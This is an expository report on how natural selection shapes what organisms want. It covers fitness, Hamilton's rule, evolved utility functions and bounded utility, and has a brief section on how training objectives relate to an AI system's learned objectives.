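# How natural selection shapes what organisms want, and how far it is a model of how agents' values form

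## What fitness and utility mean, and what is being asked

Natural selection is the process by which heritable types that leave more descendants become more common in a population. It shaped the brains of all animals that want things, yet those animals want food, sex, rank, warmth and safety, and few aim to leave descendants as such. Biologists and economists have tried to explain this mismatch and to work out what else about an animal's wants follows from how selection works. AI researchers are interested too, because they also shape systems by scoring and adjusting them, and cannot be sure what the finished system will pursue.

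### Fitness

Suppose a population of asexual organisms contains two types, and the rarer one starts as one in a thousand. Members of the common type leave an average of one surviving offspring each, and members of the rare type leave 1.1. The ratio of rare to common then grows by 10% each generation. The rare type is the majority after 73 generations and makes up 99.9% of the population after 146. This happens without any organism having to aim at anything. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, build their models of risk and time preference on this arithmetic. In these models, the type whose pattern of births and deaths gives the fastest growth comes to dominate any mixture it starts in.

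The two types differ in fitness, which is the expected contribution of a heritable type to later generations. If fitness instead meant the number of offspring actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is an old complaint against Darwin's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* sets out the usual reply among philosophers, that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. An organism can have high fitness and still die in a flood before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break.

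A one-generation average is not quite enough to define fitness either. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One organism leaves two offspring every year, and another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over ten generations the first line multiplies by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the second by 3⁵, or 243 (the entry prints 512 for the first, one doubling short). Growth compounds, so a year with few offspring reduces the numbers in every later year. In 2013 Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed defining fitness by long-run growth. Their measure takes the expected logarithm of the number of descendants at time *t*, divides it by *t*, lets *t* increase without limit, and then undoes the logarithm. For Brandon's pair this gives 2 and √3, or about 1.73, and much of what evolutionary theory says about risk starts from this difference between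 average offspring and long-run growth.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A gene can also spread through bodies other than the one whose behaviour it influences. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1964, and Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, goes back to his original definition. Inclusive fitness is a property of an individual, and one arrives at it by a kind of bookkeeping. Start with the individual's own reproduction, strip out whatever its neighbours' help or harm contributed, then add the effects that it has on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness, *r*, is zero for a random member of the population, one half for a full sibling and one for an identical twin. Hamilton's rule then states that a costly act of help spreads when

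*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring.

Among long-tailed tits near Sheffield, predators destroy a large share of nests, and some parents that fail too late in the season to start again help feed another pair's chicks. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimated each term for this behaviour. They counted only sons, because most daughters leave the study area. One extra helper raised each male fledgling's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. With 8.9 fledglings to a brood, 53% of them male, that makes 0.292 extra recruits. Multiplying by the helpers' average relatedness to the brood, only 0.16, gives 0.0467. Helping also eased the father's workload and so improved his survival, which added 0.0012. But helping lowered the helper's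 chance of living to the next season by 0.23, a loss of 0.0287 in the same units. The total weighted benefit, 0.0479, exceeds this cost by about 67%.

The estimate of 0.23 is weak because it depends on assumptions about which birds were strong. Failed parents that helped survived better (0.56) than those that had a relative nearby and declined to help (0.24). Hatchwell and colleagues take the decliners to be weak birds. They then assume that failed parents with no relative to help, which also survived at 0.56, were the same mix of weak and strong as those with one. This implies that strong birds that did not help would have survived at 0.79, which is 0.23 higher than the helpers. More generally, *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that field studies do not test the rule when they take a behaviour already present, estimate its costs and benefits, and check the inequality. The tits are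 therefore best read as an illustration of what the rule's terms mean.

Using a single *b* and a single *c* is also a simplification, because the effects of help from several individuals need not add up. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that if offspring number peaks at an intermediate amount of help, the slope of a straight line through the data does little to explain why the behaviour spread. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, adds terms to the rule for such cases. Inclusive fitness has the same weakness, since crediting each offspring to the individual that caused it only makes sense if the effects add. Birch thinks the effects are unlikely to add exactly in any real population, but that they add approximately when selection is weak in the way Hamilton had in mind.

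### Sweetness: selection, learning and conscious aims

Long-tailed tits recognise relatives by calls they learned while growing up, and many helpers feed unrelated chicks. A helper's behaviour has both an ultimate explanation, which is the reproductive advantage that spread it, and a proximate explanation, which is the mechanism that produces it in the living animal. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) judges that the ultimate explanation of help to relatives is currently more informative than the proximate one, because knowledge of the neurology is so incomplete. For human wants, the proximate explanation must be divided further, into the signal from which a brain learns and what the person consciously pursues. The taste for sugar shows that the reproductive advantage, the learning signal and the conscious goal can differ widely.

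In this case, selection favoured getting energy. Newborn mammals mostly like sweetness without having to learn it, and *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports the general belief that this draws human infants to breast milk. Species with other diets differ as one would expect. Cats are indifferent to sugar, which *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced to a broken gene for the sweet receptor. Several other strict meat-eaters lost the gene independently, presumably because they had no plant sugars to detect, as *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* notes. Birds seem to have lost it too, but hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, detect sugar with a receptor for amino acids. This history of selection is inferred from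 comparing species, not observed directly, but the inference is fairly good.

A reward function, by contrast, is the rule that generates the signal from which an agent learns during its life. The mouse's rule for sugar has at least two inputs, sweet taste in the mouth and the detection of sugar in the gut. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes mice that could choose between sugar and a calorie-free sweetener that tasted equally sweet to them, and that came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. Sensors in the gut detected the sugar, and nerve fibres carried the signal to the brainstem. When experimenters silenced that pathway, the mice never acquired the preference, though they were still as attracted to sweet things as before. Dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large part in reward learning, responds to both inputs. *Dietary sugars* reports that sweet taste in the mouth releases it, and *Hypothalamic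 melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that in rodents sucrose also releases it when the animal cannot taste it. Most of this work is in rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that it does not establish how children choose food.

A person's conscious aim can differ from both what selection favoured and the reward signal. A child who wants ice cream is thinking of ice cream, not energy or dopamine. An adult who orders a diet drink deliberately seeks sweetness without energy, although selection favoured the taste because sweet things carried energy. Tasting the drink still triggers the reward signal. An argument that goes straight from "selection favoured energy" to "people want calories" leaves out both the signal and the conscious aim.

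### Utility

Economists describe wants with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value an agent acts to maximise. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

If an animal's utilities are 0 for no food, 6 for a small meal and 10 for a large one, it will choose a guaranteed small meal over an even chance of a large meal or nothing, because the gamble's expected utility is only 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent whose choices between gambles meet a short list of consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.

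Multiplying every utility by ten and adding 32 doesn't change the animal's choice, because the small meal, now worth 132 − 40 = 92, still beats the gamble, now worth 82. The same is true for any positive multiplier and any added constant, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility function is bounded if it stays between finite upper and lower limits however good or bad the outcome. Rescaling can move the upper limit from 10 to 132, so the number itself is arbitrary. But rescaling can't make a finite limit infinite, so whether a limit exists is a real question.

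An upper limit on utility affects which gambles an animal will accept. If 10 is the most that any outcome can be worth to this animal, no prize would induce it to give up the certain small meal for less than a 60% chance of the prize and otherwise nothing. If there were no upper limit, then at any odds, even one in a million, some prize would be large enough for it to take the gamble. The limit would make no difference to an agent that only ever chose between certain outcomes. Its utilities would only rank those outcomes, so an unbounded scale could be compressed into a bounded one without changing any of its choices.

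Economists usually treat utility as a summary of choices. If an agent chooses consistently enough, an economist can write down a function that fits. Robson and Robalino argue instead for "substantive utility", a measurable quantity of neural activity that causes the choice. (They add, more tentatively, that an animal may feel it as pleasure.) A summary can be as fine-grained as one likes, but neural activity is noisy, so an agent that runs on it may have limited discrimination, an inability to tell apart options whose values differ by less than some threshold. If so, we can ask where on the scale of values selection would make discrimination most precise.

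Some authors have treated fitness and utility as nearly the same quantity, because selection spreads what has the highest fitness and agents choose what has the highest utility. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, grants that the two will often rank options alike, because an animal that prefers what is biologically good for it tends to do better. But the rankings can differ, above all in humans, among whom a taste for the popular or the entertaining can spread regardless of its effect on reproduction. His deeper objection is that fitness and utility play different roles. Selection proceeds by small improvements on what already exists and can stop at a local peak, while the agent of economic theory picks the best of all its available actions. He also compares prairie dogs, whose tunnels spare them swings in temperature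 they would otherwise have to withstand, with people who change their wants to fit what they can get. In both cases, the values of the options change to favor the one already taken. Biologists see nothing wrong with this in prairie dogs, but most economists and philosophers are suspicious of it in people, which seems reason enough to keep fitness and utility distinct.

### How training produces an AI system

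A current AI system is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Its developers choose a training objective, which is the quantity used to score the system during training, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text or how highly a human judge or an automatic checker rates its answer. When the score is a reward, the rule that determines it is called a reward function, as in the mouse. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each number would affect the score, adjusts them all slightly to improve it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a system that scores well. Whatever the system itself pursues, if anything, is its learned objective, which part of the literature calls a mesa-objective. The developers specify the training objective but not the learned objective, so the two may or may not match. Researchers dispute how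 closely any of this resembles natural selection.

### The questions and the evidence

This report is about three questions. The first is why organisms that selection shaped for fitness want food, sex, status and comfort rather than fitness itself. The second is what utility function selection would give them, including whether it would have an upper limit, whether it would assign the same value to slightly different outcomes, and how it would treat risk, delay and other individuals. The third is how far the answers apply to other agents, including trained AI systems.

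The evidence comes in several kinds. Mathematical models can be used to prove that one utility function outgrows its rivals, given assumptions about the ancestral environment, the conditions in which selection acted. Laboratory measurements show how neurons and people assign value today, but not how they came to do so. In some experiments, objectives evolve in animals or simulations, under conditions far simpler than any ancestral environment. Field studies of organisms whose surroundings changed faster than their preferences show most clearly that a want can outlast its advantage. Much of the discussion of AI rests on analogies with evolution, which are easy to propose and hard to check. Tests on trained AI systems are more direct, but they bear only on the third question.

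## Why selection gives organisms wants other than offspring

Hardly any organism wants descendants above all else, although one that did, and reasoned well about how to get them, would seem to be the ideal product of natural selection. Such an organism would eat because food leads to offspring, and it would lose interest in any food that didn't. Economists who study why organisms want other things mostly explain it by differences in information. A long line of ancestors has in effect tested things that no individual could learn in one lifetime, while each individual sees things that no ancestor ever met, such as where the berries are this week.

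### Selection as principal, organism as agent

In 1994 the game theorist Ken Binmore proposed treating the relation between selection and an organism as a principal-agent problem. The usual example in economics is the owner of a firm (the principal) and the manager she hires (the agent). The manager knows the daily business and how hard he works. The owner sees only the profits, which depend partly on luck, so she writes a contract that rewards the manager for doing what she would want done. In the biological version, selection is the principal, the organism is the agent, and the organism's utility function is the contract. The analogy is inexact. Selection can shape what the organism wants, which no employer can do, but it cannot pass its information on to the organism, as Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*.

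Selection does not know or choose anything, though the economists write as if it did. "Nature knows that fat is good" is short for a long history in which types that liked fat outgrew types that did not, until every survivor inherited the liking. The models are about how an organism can combine this inherited information with local information it gathers itself.

Robson and Robalino work through the case of a forager that divides its time between several foods and, for each food, picks a place to look. Offspring arrive at a rate λ that depends on the whole diet:

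λ(π₁*p*₁, π₂*p*₂, …)

Here πᵢ is the share of time the forager spends on food *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the rate at which the chosen place yields it. More of any food raises λ, but the size of the increase can depend on what else the forager eats.

Yields change too fast for selection to follow, but the forager can observe them. If they had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the entire routine, including when and where to forage, and the forager would have had nothing to decide. How a diet turns into offspring, which is λ, is stable. In Robson and Robalino's solution, selection therefore builds λ into the forager as its utility function, that is, as a set of tastes, and leaves the forager to find the best places and divide its time.

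For example, suppose λ is the square root of berry intake plus the square root of fish intake, so that extra food of either kind adds more to λ when the forager has eaten little of it. In a year when the best places yield berries at a rate of 0.6 and fish at 0.2, the forager gets the highest λ, 0.89, by spending three quarters of its time on berries. If the two yields then swap, a forager with these tastes swaps its hours and keeps a λ of 0.89, while one with a fixed timetable drops to 0.77 and has 13% fewer offspring.

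Robson (2001) had earlier made a similar case in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, using a two-armed bandit, a choice between two gambles whose odds the player can discover only by playing. He showed that an individual can adapt quickly to any odds if the utility it gets from each outcome reflects how many offspring that outcome is expected to bring. The individual needs only a simple rule of thumb for when to stop experimenting, and no beliefs about probabilities. He also proved a converse, that an individual following any rule that does as well as possible under all odds must choose as if it had that utility function.

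### Why utility is not simply offspring

The forager's utility function ranks diets, although food is only a means to offspring. To rank diets by the offspring they produce, the forager would have to learn from how many offspring it had on each diet, and Robson and Robalino argue that offspring are too few for this. In a population of constant size, an asexual individual leaves one offspring on average and a couple leaves two.

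Their example has two options. Option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, so it averages 5/3. Option B has the chances the other way round and averages 4/3. An individual that cares only about offspring, and has no idea which option is better, tries each once. It then commits to whichever gave more, or tosses a coin if they tied. A wins outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and in half of those cases the coin picks A, which adds 2/9. The individual therefore commits to A only two times in three, and its average is

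2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 ≈ 1.56 offspring,

against 1.67 for an individual that inherits a preference for A. The type with the inherited preference grows faster by a factor of 15/14, or about 7% a generation. If the two types start out equal in number, after 50 generations the inherited preference leads by about 31 to 1.

The learner would improve slowly with more trials. It would need twelve trials of each option to be right 95% of the time, and by then it would have produced about 36 offspring.

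The inherited preference wins because A stays the better option. Suppose instead that the better option varied unpredictably between generations, with A and B each better half the time. The type that always prefers A would then multiply by 5/3 in some generations and by 4/3 in others, for a long-run growth factor of 1.49 per generation. The learner, which multiplies by 1.56 in every generation, would overtake it. With these numbers, the inherited preference wins only if A is better in more than about 69% of generations. So the example explains inborn tastes for things whose value has been steady for a very long time, such as energy or warmth, but it gives no reason to expect an inborn taste for a particular valley, whose value can change.

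### Wants that correct mistaken beliefs

Even an animal with plenty of experience may misjudge how its actions lead to offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, use this to explain why selection gives organisms other wants. They show that if an agent fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, a utility function that counted only descendants would do strictly better than one that also put weight on food or sex. Wanting food for its own sake therefore helps an agent reproduce only because its beliefs are faulty.

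In their model the agent can accept or reject an option, say a chance to eat something that is risky to get. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, with probability *q*. It cannot see *p* and *q* directly and has to estimate them from imperfect signals. Call its estimate of *p* − *q* δ. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth an extra *y*, so it eats whenever

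*y* + δ > 0.

If *y* is zero, the agent eats only when it believes that eating improves its chances. Selection acts on *y*, and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

In words, the agent should be undecided in exactly those cases where eating makes no difference on average.

One of their examples measures how much a taste for food can help an agent. The agent observes *p* perfectly, and *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It knows nothing useful about *q*, the chance of getting by without the food. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1, so the agent tends to overestimate it. When the agent judges the two options equal, eating is better by 1/6 on average, and the best *y* is 1/3. The success rate is 50% for an agent with no taste for food, 52.5% for one with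 the optimal taste, and 55.6% for one that knows both probabilities. The optimal taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

The size of *y* depends on the agent's errors in close calls, because a little more liking changes its behaviour only there. It does not depend directly on how valuable food is, or on how wrong the agent is on average. Suppose that when the agent estimates the advantage of eating at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If its estimate is typically 0.6, the truth is typically 0.4, so it usually overestimates the advantage. But when it thinks the options are equal, eating is better by 0.1. The best *y* is 0.2, which pushes an already over-keen agent further towards food. The less its estimates track the truth, the larger *y* becomes. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, *y* would be 1, enough for the agent to eat almost whatever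 it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels see blinking this way, since people can put it off for only a few seconds and are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea. Conversely, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection gave organisms such tastes, instead of improving their beliefs, because tastes are much easier to adjust. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do, the ones whose choices turn out best will leave more descendants, however complicated the chemistry that links carrots to survival. Building in an understanding of vitamin A would take trial and error over a vastly larger range of possible brains. Individuals can't make up for this by learning, because many generations of plenty may come before a famine. Slow calculation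 may be another obstacle. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* list it among the reasons why an evolved utility function might be simpler than fitness. These explanations are plausible, but they aren't part of the proof. The model assumes that the agent must interpret every signal by the same rule, and shows that even the best such rule usually leaves errors that a taste can reduce.

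The same reasoning can also explain temptation. An ancestral hunter often had good information about whether today's hunt was too dangerous, but poor information about whether he could safely skip a meal, because famines were rare and hard to foresee. A strong liking for meat would have stopped him from skipping meals, but it would also have sent him on hunts he should have avoided. Selection can separate the two decisions by making him feel worse when he leaves visible food uneaten. Meat within reach then tempts him more than meat he would have to go and find. People who put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner to avoid eating them are coping with this kind of temptation. On this account, their inner conflict would have been useful in the ancestral environment too, so it doesn't arise only because the environment has changed. The example illustrates the model more than it tests it,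 though, because other theories of self-control also predict that people will hide the cashews.

### How strong a want should be

Rayo and Robson ask how far an inherited want should override the individual's own judgement. In their simplest example, the individual chooses an amount *x* of something, and fitness falls with the squared distance between *x* and the best amount, σ, which nobody knows exactly. Ancestral experience suggests that the best amount is *s*, while local conditions suggest *t*. The best choice is a weighted average, *ws* + (1 − *w*)*t*, where the weight *w* is high if the inherited information is more precise than the local kind. The individual knows only *t*. It will still make the best choice if its utility function is

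*U* = −(*x* − σ)² − [*w*/(1 − *w*)](*x* − *s*)².

The left-hand term is fitness, and the other is a pull towards the ancestral amount.

Suppose ancestral experience suggests 10 units of food, the individual's own evidence suggests 14, and the inherited information should get three quarters of the weight. The pull toward 10 then has a weight of 3, and the individual chooses 11. Judging by its own evidence alone, a twelfth unit would raise its expected fitness, because the loss from missing the target of 14 would shrink from 9 to 4. But its utility would drop from −12 to −16, so it stops at 11. The extra utility of a good therefore need not match its extra fitness value, even in the environment where the want evolved, because the want also corrects for what the individual doesn't know. If local information were perfect, this correction would vanish and the individual would want only fitness.

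The strength of a want is therefore a poor guide to how much its object matters for fitness. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker crossing Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers. Each river is less dangerous than a bear, but there are so many rivers that they are the greater danger overall. Inherited fear can settle whether to approach a large animal with fangs, because there is rarely a good reason to do so. There are often good reasons to cross a river, and they depend on the particular place. The hiker's story is an anecdote, but Rayo and Robson also cite experiments with rhesus monkeys. The monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they readily learn it by watching another monkey act afraid. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. We would expect this if the monkeys inherited information about snakes that was precise enough for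 a small hint to set off the fear.

Two other designs would lead to the same choices in this model. One is an individual that is born knowing *s* and wants only fitness. Rayo and Robson reject it as unrealistic, since people are not born knowing, for example, that a mate's immune system should be compatible with their own (though compatible mates do seem to smell good). The other is an automaton with a built-in response to every possible value of *t*. They reject this because the list of responses would be immense, though they call this argument speculative. They allow that humans may have ended up with tastes by historical accident. Their theorem shows that once tastes like these existed, there was no selection pressure to replace them, but it does not explain why animals got tastes in the first place.

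### *Thou Art Godshatter* and adaptation execution

*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) offers a historical answer and is often cited in later writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Yudkowsky asks why evolution built brains that would invent condoms when it could have built minds that care only about inclusive fitness. He grants that such minds are possible in principle. They wouldn't need hunger if they knew that starving animals don't reproduce, or curiosity if they knew that finding things out tends to help them reproduce.

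His explanation is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. An early animal could not work out that eating sugary food in autumn would build the fat it needed to survive the winter and mate in spring. If it found apples rewarding, it only had to work out how to get more of them. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, because this took a much smaller change than rebuilding all their motives around fitness. Nobody formulated the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. The title refers to the result, in which evolution's one criterion has shattered into many separate desires.

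The essay presents no model or data, but the order of events it relies on is credible. Robson infers the same order from anatomy, because the brain's reward centres lie in evolutionarily old structures, while deliberate decision-making depends on the frontal lobes, which expanded more recently. Yudkowsky agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels that sufficient knowledge would make separate wants unnecessary, but they disagree about how permanent the wants are. For Samuelson and Swinkels, tastes stay useful as long as brains can't tailor their beliefs to every situation. Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of selection on reasoning creatures might produce real fitness maximisers.

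John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, stated the general claim in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992): "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for fitness in the past. Selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit its present situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses the sense of taste as an example. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Tooby and Cosmides's earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), argues that present conditions explain nothing about how an organism is built. Except by luck, its behaviour still serves fitness only where the present resembles the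 past in the ways that its adaptations depend on.

Executing instructions can be a way of maximising something, as when a chess program follows its instructions to maximise its chances of winning. But executing adaptations and maximising fitness lead to different behaviour when conditions change. A fitness maximiser would stop eating sugar once sugar stopped helping it, while an adaptation executer would carry on eating it. Rayo and Robson point to the fall in human birth rates as incomes rose, which is hard to reconcile with people wanting offspring above everything else. Organisms could still have a utility function. Maximising it could be the adaptation that an organism executes, provided that the function ranks things like food and sex and not fitness itself.

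### Whether selection would build a utility function at all

In Robson's models, individuals who choose flexibly according to a utility function outcompete automatons whose genes fix every choice. The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen objects, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), that nobody has shown that human ancestors ever competed with such automatons. He thinks humans more likely evolved a collection of specialised mechanisms, or modules, and quick rules of thumb, each triggered by a particular kind of situation.

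Following Tooby and Cosmides among others, he argues for modules on the grounds that finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding predators are different problems with different best solutions. A general-purpose problem-solver would handle each of them less well, more slowly and with more errors. He also cites experiments in which people often fail to apply a simple rule of logic (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P) but do much better when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social agreement. An organism made of modules can still be flexible, because different situations switch on different mechanisms. Its desires would be products of those mechanisms and could change during its life, whereas the economists' model starts from fixed tastes.

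Vromen also questions how much Robson's bandit result shows. The individual in that model alternates between the two arms, tracks how much more utility one has given than the other, and stays with the arm that is ahead once the gap is large enough. This takes a good memory, which Vromen finds odd to assume in creatures whose wants were still evolving. He proposes a simpler ancestor that repeats a choice if the last try was satisfying enough and otherwise switches. It might switch back and forth forever, even with exactly the utility function Robson recommends. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of intelligence better than the advantage of utility.

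Robson and Vromen also disagree about whether a utility function takes fewer resources to build than a full set of instructions. In a 2002 paper that Vromen quotes, Robson argued that it does, because the brain has to store only one value for each option, whereas instructions might have to cover each pair of options. For 10 options that is 10 values against 45 pairs, and for 100 options it is 100 against 4,950. Vromen asks why inborn instructions should cover pairs at all. He adds that Robson leaves out the resources needed to compare options afresh each time the animal chooses.

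If an animal chooses consistently and its genes don't settle each pair of options separately, the obvious alternative is that they rank all the options. Such a ranking is already a crude utility function, good enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain but not between gambles. Separate modules would still have to resolve conflicts, because they share one body. Thirst may draw an antelope towards a waterhole while fear of lions keeps it away, and it can't act on both. If fear always came first, the antelope would die of thirst wherever lions were common, so its choice has to depend on how thirsty it is and how close the lions are. An animal that settles many such conflicts consistently is weighing its wants on something like a common scale, whatever mechanisms produced them.

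This reply works best where animals face many combinations of wants that their ancestors never met. Vromen accepts that the benefits of flexible choice can outweigh its added drawbacks if there is enough novelty, so much of the dispute depends on how novel ancestral problems were, which neither he nor Robson measures. Robson's converse theorem can't settle the dispute, because it shows only that a successful rule must produce choices as if it had a utility function. As Vromen notes, a pure automaton could meet that condition. Showing that a utility function physically exists in the brain therefore requires evidence from brains. The case for wants other than offspring does not depend on whether one exists. A module that responds to sweetness or to the shape of a snake is no closer to aiming at offspring than a utility function over foods is. Selection would favour either one because offspring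 are too few to learn from and no animal knows enough about what produces them.

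## Whether selection would favour bounded utility and limited discrimination

An animal that weighs its wants on a common scale must use nerve cells, which can fire only so fast and vary in their response to the same input. In economists' models, the utility function that would serve such an animal best is steep over the outcomes the animal is likely to meet and flat elsewhere, and the steep part moves when conditions change. Utility has an upper and a lower limit in these models mostly because the economists assumed so, but whether selection would favour a limit depends on what the limit applies to.

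### The best use of a limited signal

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, consider someone gathering fruit. Fruit stands for anything tangible that helped ancestors to reproduce, including health and the well-being of kin. She looks over the landscape, chooses an action, such as climbing a particular tree, and gathers an amount of fruit *y* that depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. Her happiness is then *V*(*y*). She inherits the function *V*, and selection favours whichever *V* leads to the most fruit on average. She chooses between trees by comparing the average happiness she can expect from each.

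Her happiness can't go below 0 or above 1, because the body can only produce emotions of limited strength. She also can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount ε, so she picks at random among all the actions within ε of the best one. The best *V* is the one that leaves the fewest bad actions in this set.

To find it, compare the best action with the worst one that she still confuses with it. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the probability densities of fruit under these two actions, their expected happiness differs by

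∫ *V*(*y*) [*f*₁(*y*) − *f*₂(*y*)] d*y*.

This is largest if *V* is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. In the model, luck adds the same single-peaked spread to every action's yield, so the two densities cross only once, between their peaks. So the best *V* is a single step, from no happiness below the crossing point to full happiness above it. As ε shrinks, the two actions get closer together and the step moves to the average yield of the best action. Rayo and Becker note that the same mathematics describes a worker's bonus with a fixed maximum. The employer gets the most effort by paying the whole bonus when output passes a target and none of it otherwise.

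Suppose luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average yield is 1 for the best tree and 0.9 for a slightly worse one. If *V* rises in a straight line from 0 at a yield of −4 (a heavy net loss of energy) to 1 at a yield of 6, a range that covers practically everything that can happen, each unit of fruit adds 0.1 of happiness. The two trees then differ by only 0.01 in average happiness. If *V* instead jumps from 0 to 1 at a yield of 0.95, the gatherer has a 52% chance of reaching that yield with the best tree and a 48% chance with the other, so the difference in average happiness is about 0.04.

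If she can feel only differences larger than 0.02, then with the straight line she cannot choose between any trees that average 0.8 or more. With a step in the best position, she confuses the best tree only with those that average about 0.95 or more. If the available trees are evenly spread over these ranges and she picks at random, she loses an average of 0.1 units of fruit with the line and 0.025 with the step.

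### Why the result needs both constraints

If the gatherer could feel any difference, however small, she would choose the best tree with either function, or with any other *V* that rises throughout. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) makes the same point about limits on utility in general. If *z* is fitness, a utility of *A* + *Bz* with a small enough *B* gives any range of outcomes values between 0 and 1 and still ranks the outcomes correctly.

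If happiness had no limits, a fixed ε would do no lasting harm, because selection could multiply *V* until every difference that mattered was larger than ε. The smallest difference she can feel provides a natural unit of utility, so the unit is no longer arbitrary. In the example, the range is 1 and ε is 0.02, which leaves room for 50 noticeable differences between misery and bliss. A wider range would improve her choices only if ε didn't grow in proportion.

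Rayo and Becker assume both limits and say that selection would favour wider bounds and finer discrimination (a smaller ε) if these required no extra resources. They expect that both would, because stronger emotions would presumably take more energy to produce and finer discrimination might require measuring the same thing repeatedly. Robson and Samuelson also treat the bounds as a physical constraint, citing experiments in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres stop responding to further increases in electrical stimulation. Both models therefore show how an animal could best use a range that is already limited, not that selection favours bounded utility.

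In an appendix, Rayo and Becker replace the hard limits with a cost that rises as happiness moves away from some neutral level *V*₀. The cost is |*V* − *V*₀|ⁿ/*n*, where a larger *n* makes extreme feelings relatively more expensive. When luck is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best happiness function above the reference point *ŷ* is

*V* − *V*₀ = (*y* − *ŷ*)^(1/(*n*−1)),

with a mirror image below it. If *n* is 2, this is a straight line. If *n* is 4, it is a cube root, so a yield 8 units above the reference point brings 2 units of happiness and a yield 1,000 above it brings 10. As *n* increases, the curve gets closer to the single step. The curves in between have the S-shape that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed for the way people value gains and losses.

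None of these curves has an upper limit as long as *n* is finite. When luck is normally distributed, a higher yield is always stronger evidence of a good choice, so the best reward always rises with yield. But if luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails, an enormous yield is hardly better evidence than a large one, because freak luck is the more likely explanation for both. The same calculation with *n* = 2 then gives a curve that levels off. So if extreme feelings are hard to produce but not impossible, whether the best utility function is bounded depends on how often ancestors had extreme luck.

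The single step also relies on luck being the same for every action. Suppose the gatherer can choose between 0.9 units of fruit for certain and a one-in-ten chance of 1.1 units, with nothing otherwise. With a step at 0.95, the certain fruit gives her no happiness and the gamble gives her 0.1 on average. She would take the gamble, although it yields only 0.11 units of fruit on average. Animals often have to choose between safe and risky options, and a function this extreme would serve them badly.

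### Why the reference point moves

If a good season raises the average yields of the two trees to 6 and 5.9, the gatherer is almost sure to clear a step at 0.95 with either tree, so the expected happiness from the two trees differs by only about 0.00000015. The straight line still separates them by 0.005, about half as much as before, because only about half the outcomes now lie beyond its upper end. A steep function is more accurate when it is in the right place, but it becomes nearly useless when yields move far from it.

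One remedy is for the step to move. In Rayo and Becker's model, the best reference point is the yield that the gatherer should expect if she chooses well, given everything that can help predict it. If conditions drift, so that each season's yield equals the last one plus some luck, the reference point is last season's yield, and she is happy whenever she beats it. If her luck doesn't carry over but her neighbours share the same weather, the reference point is their average yield, because it shows how much of her result was due to the weather.

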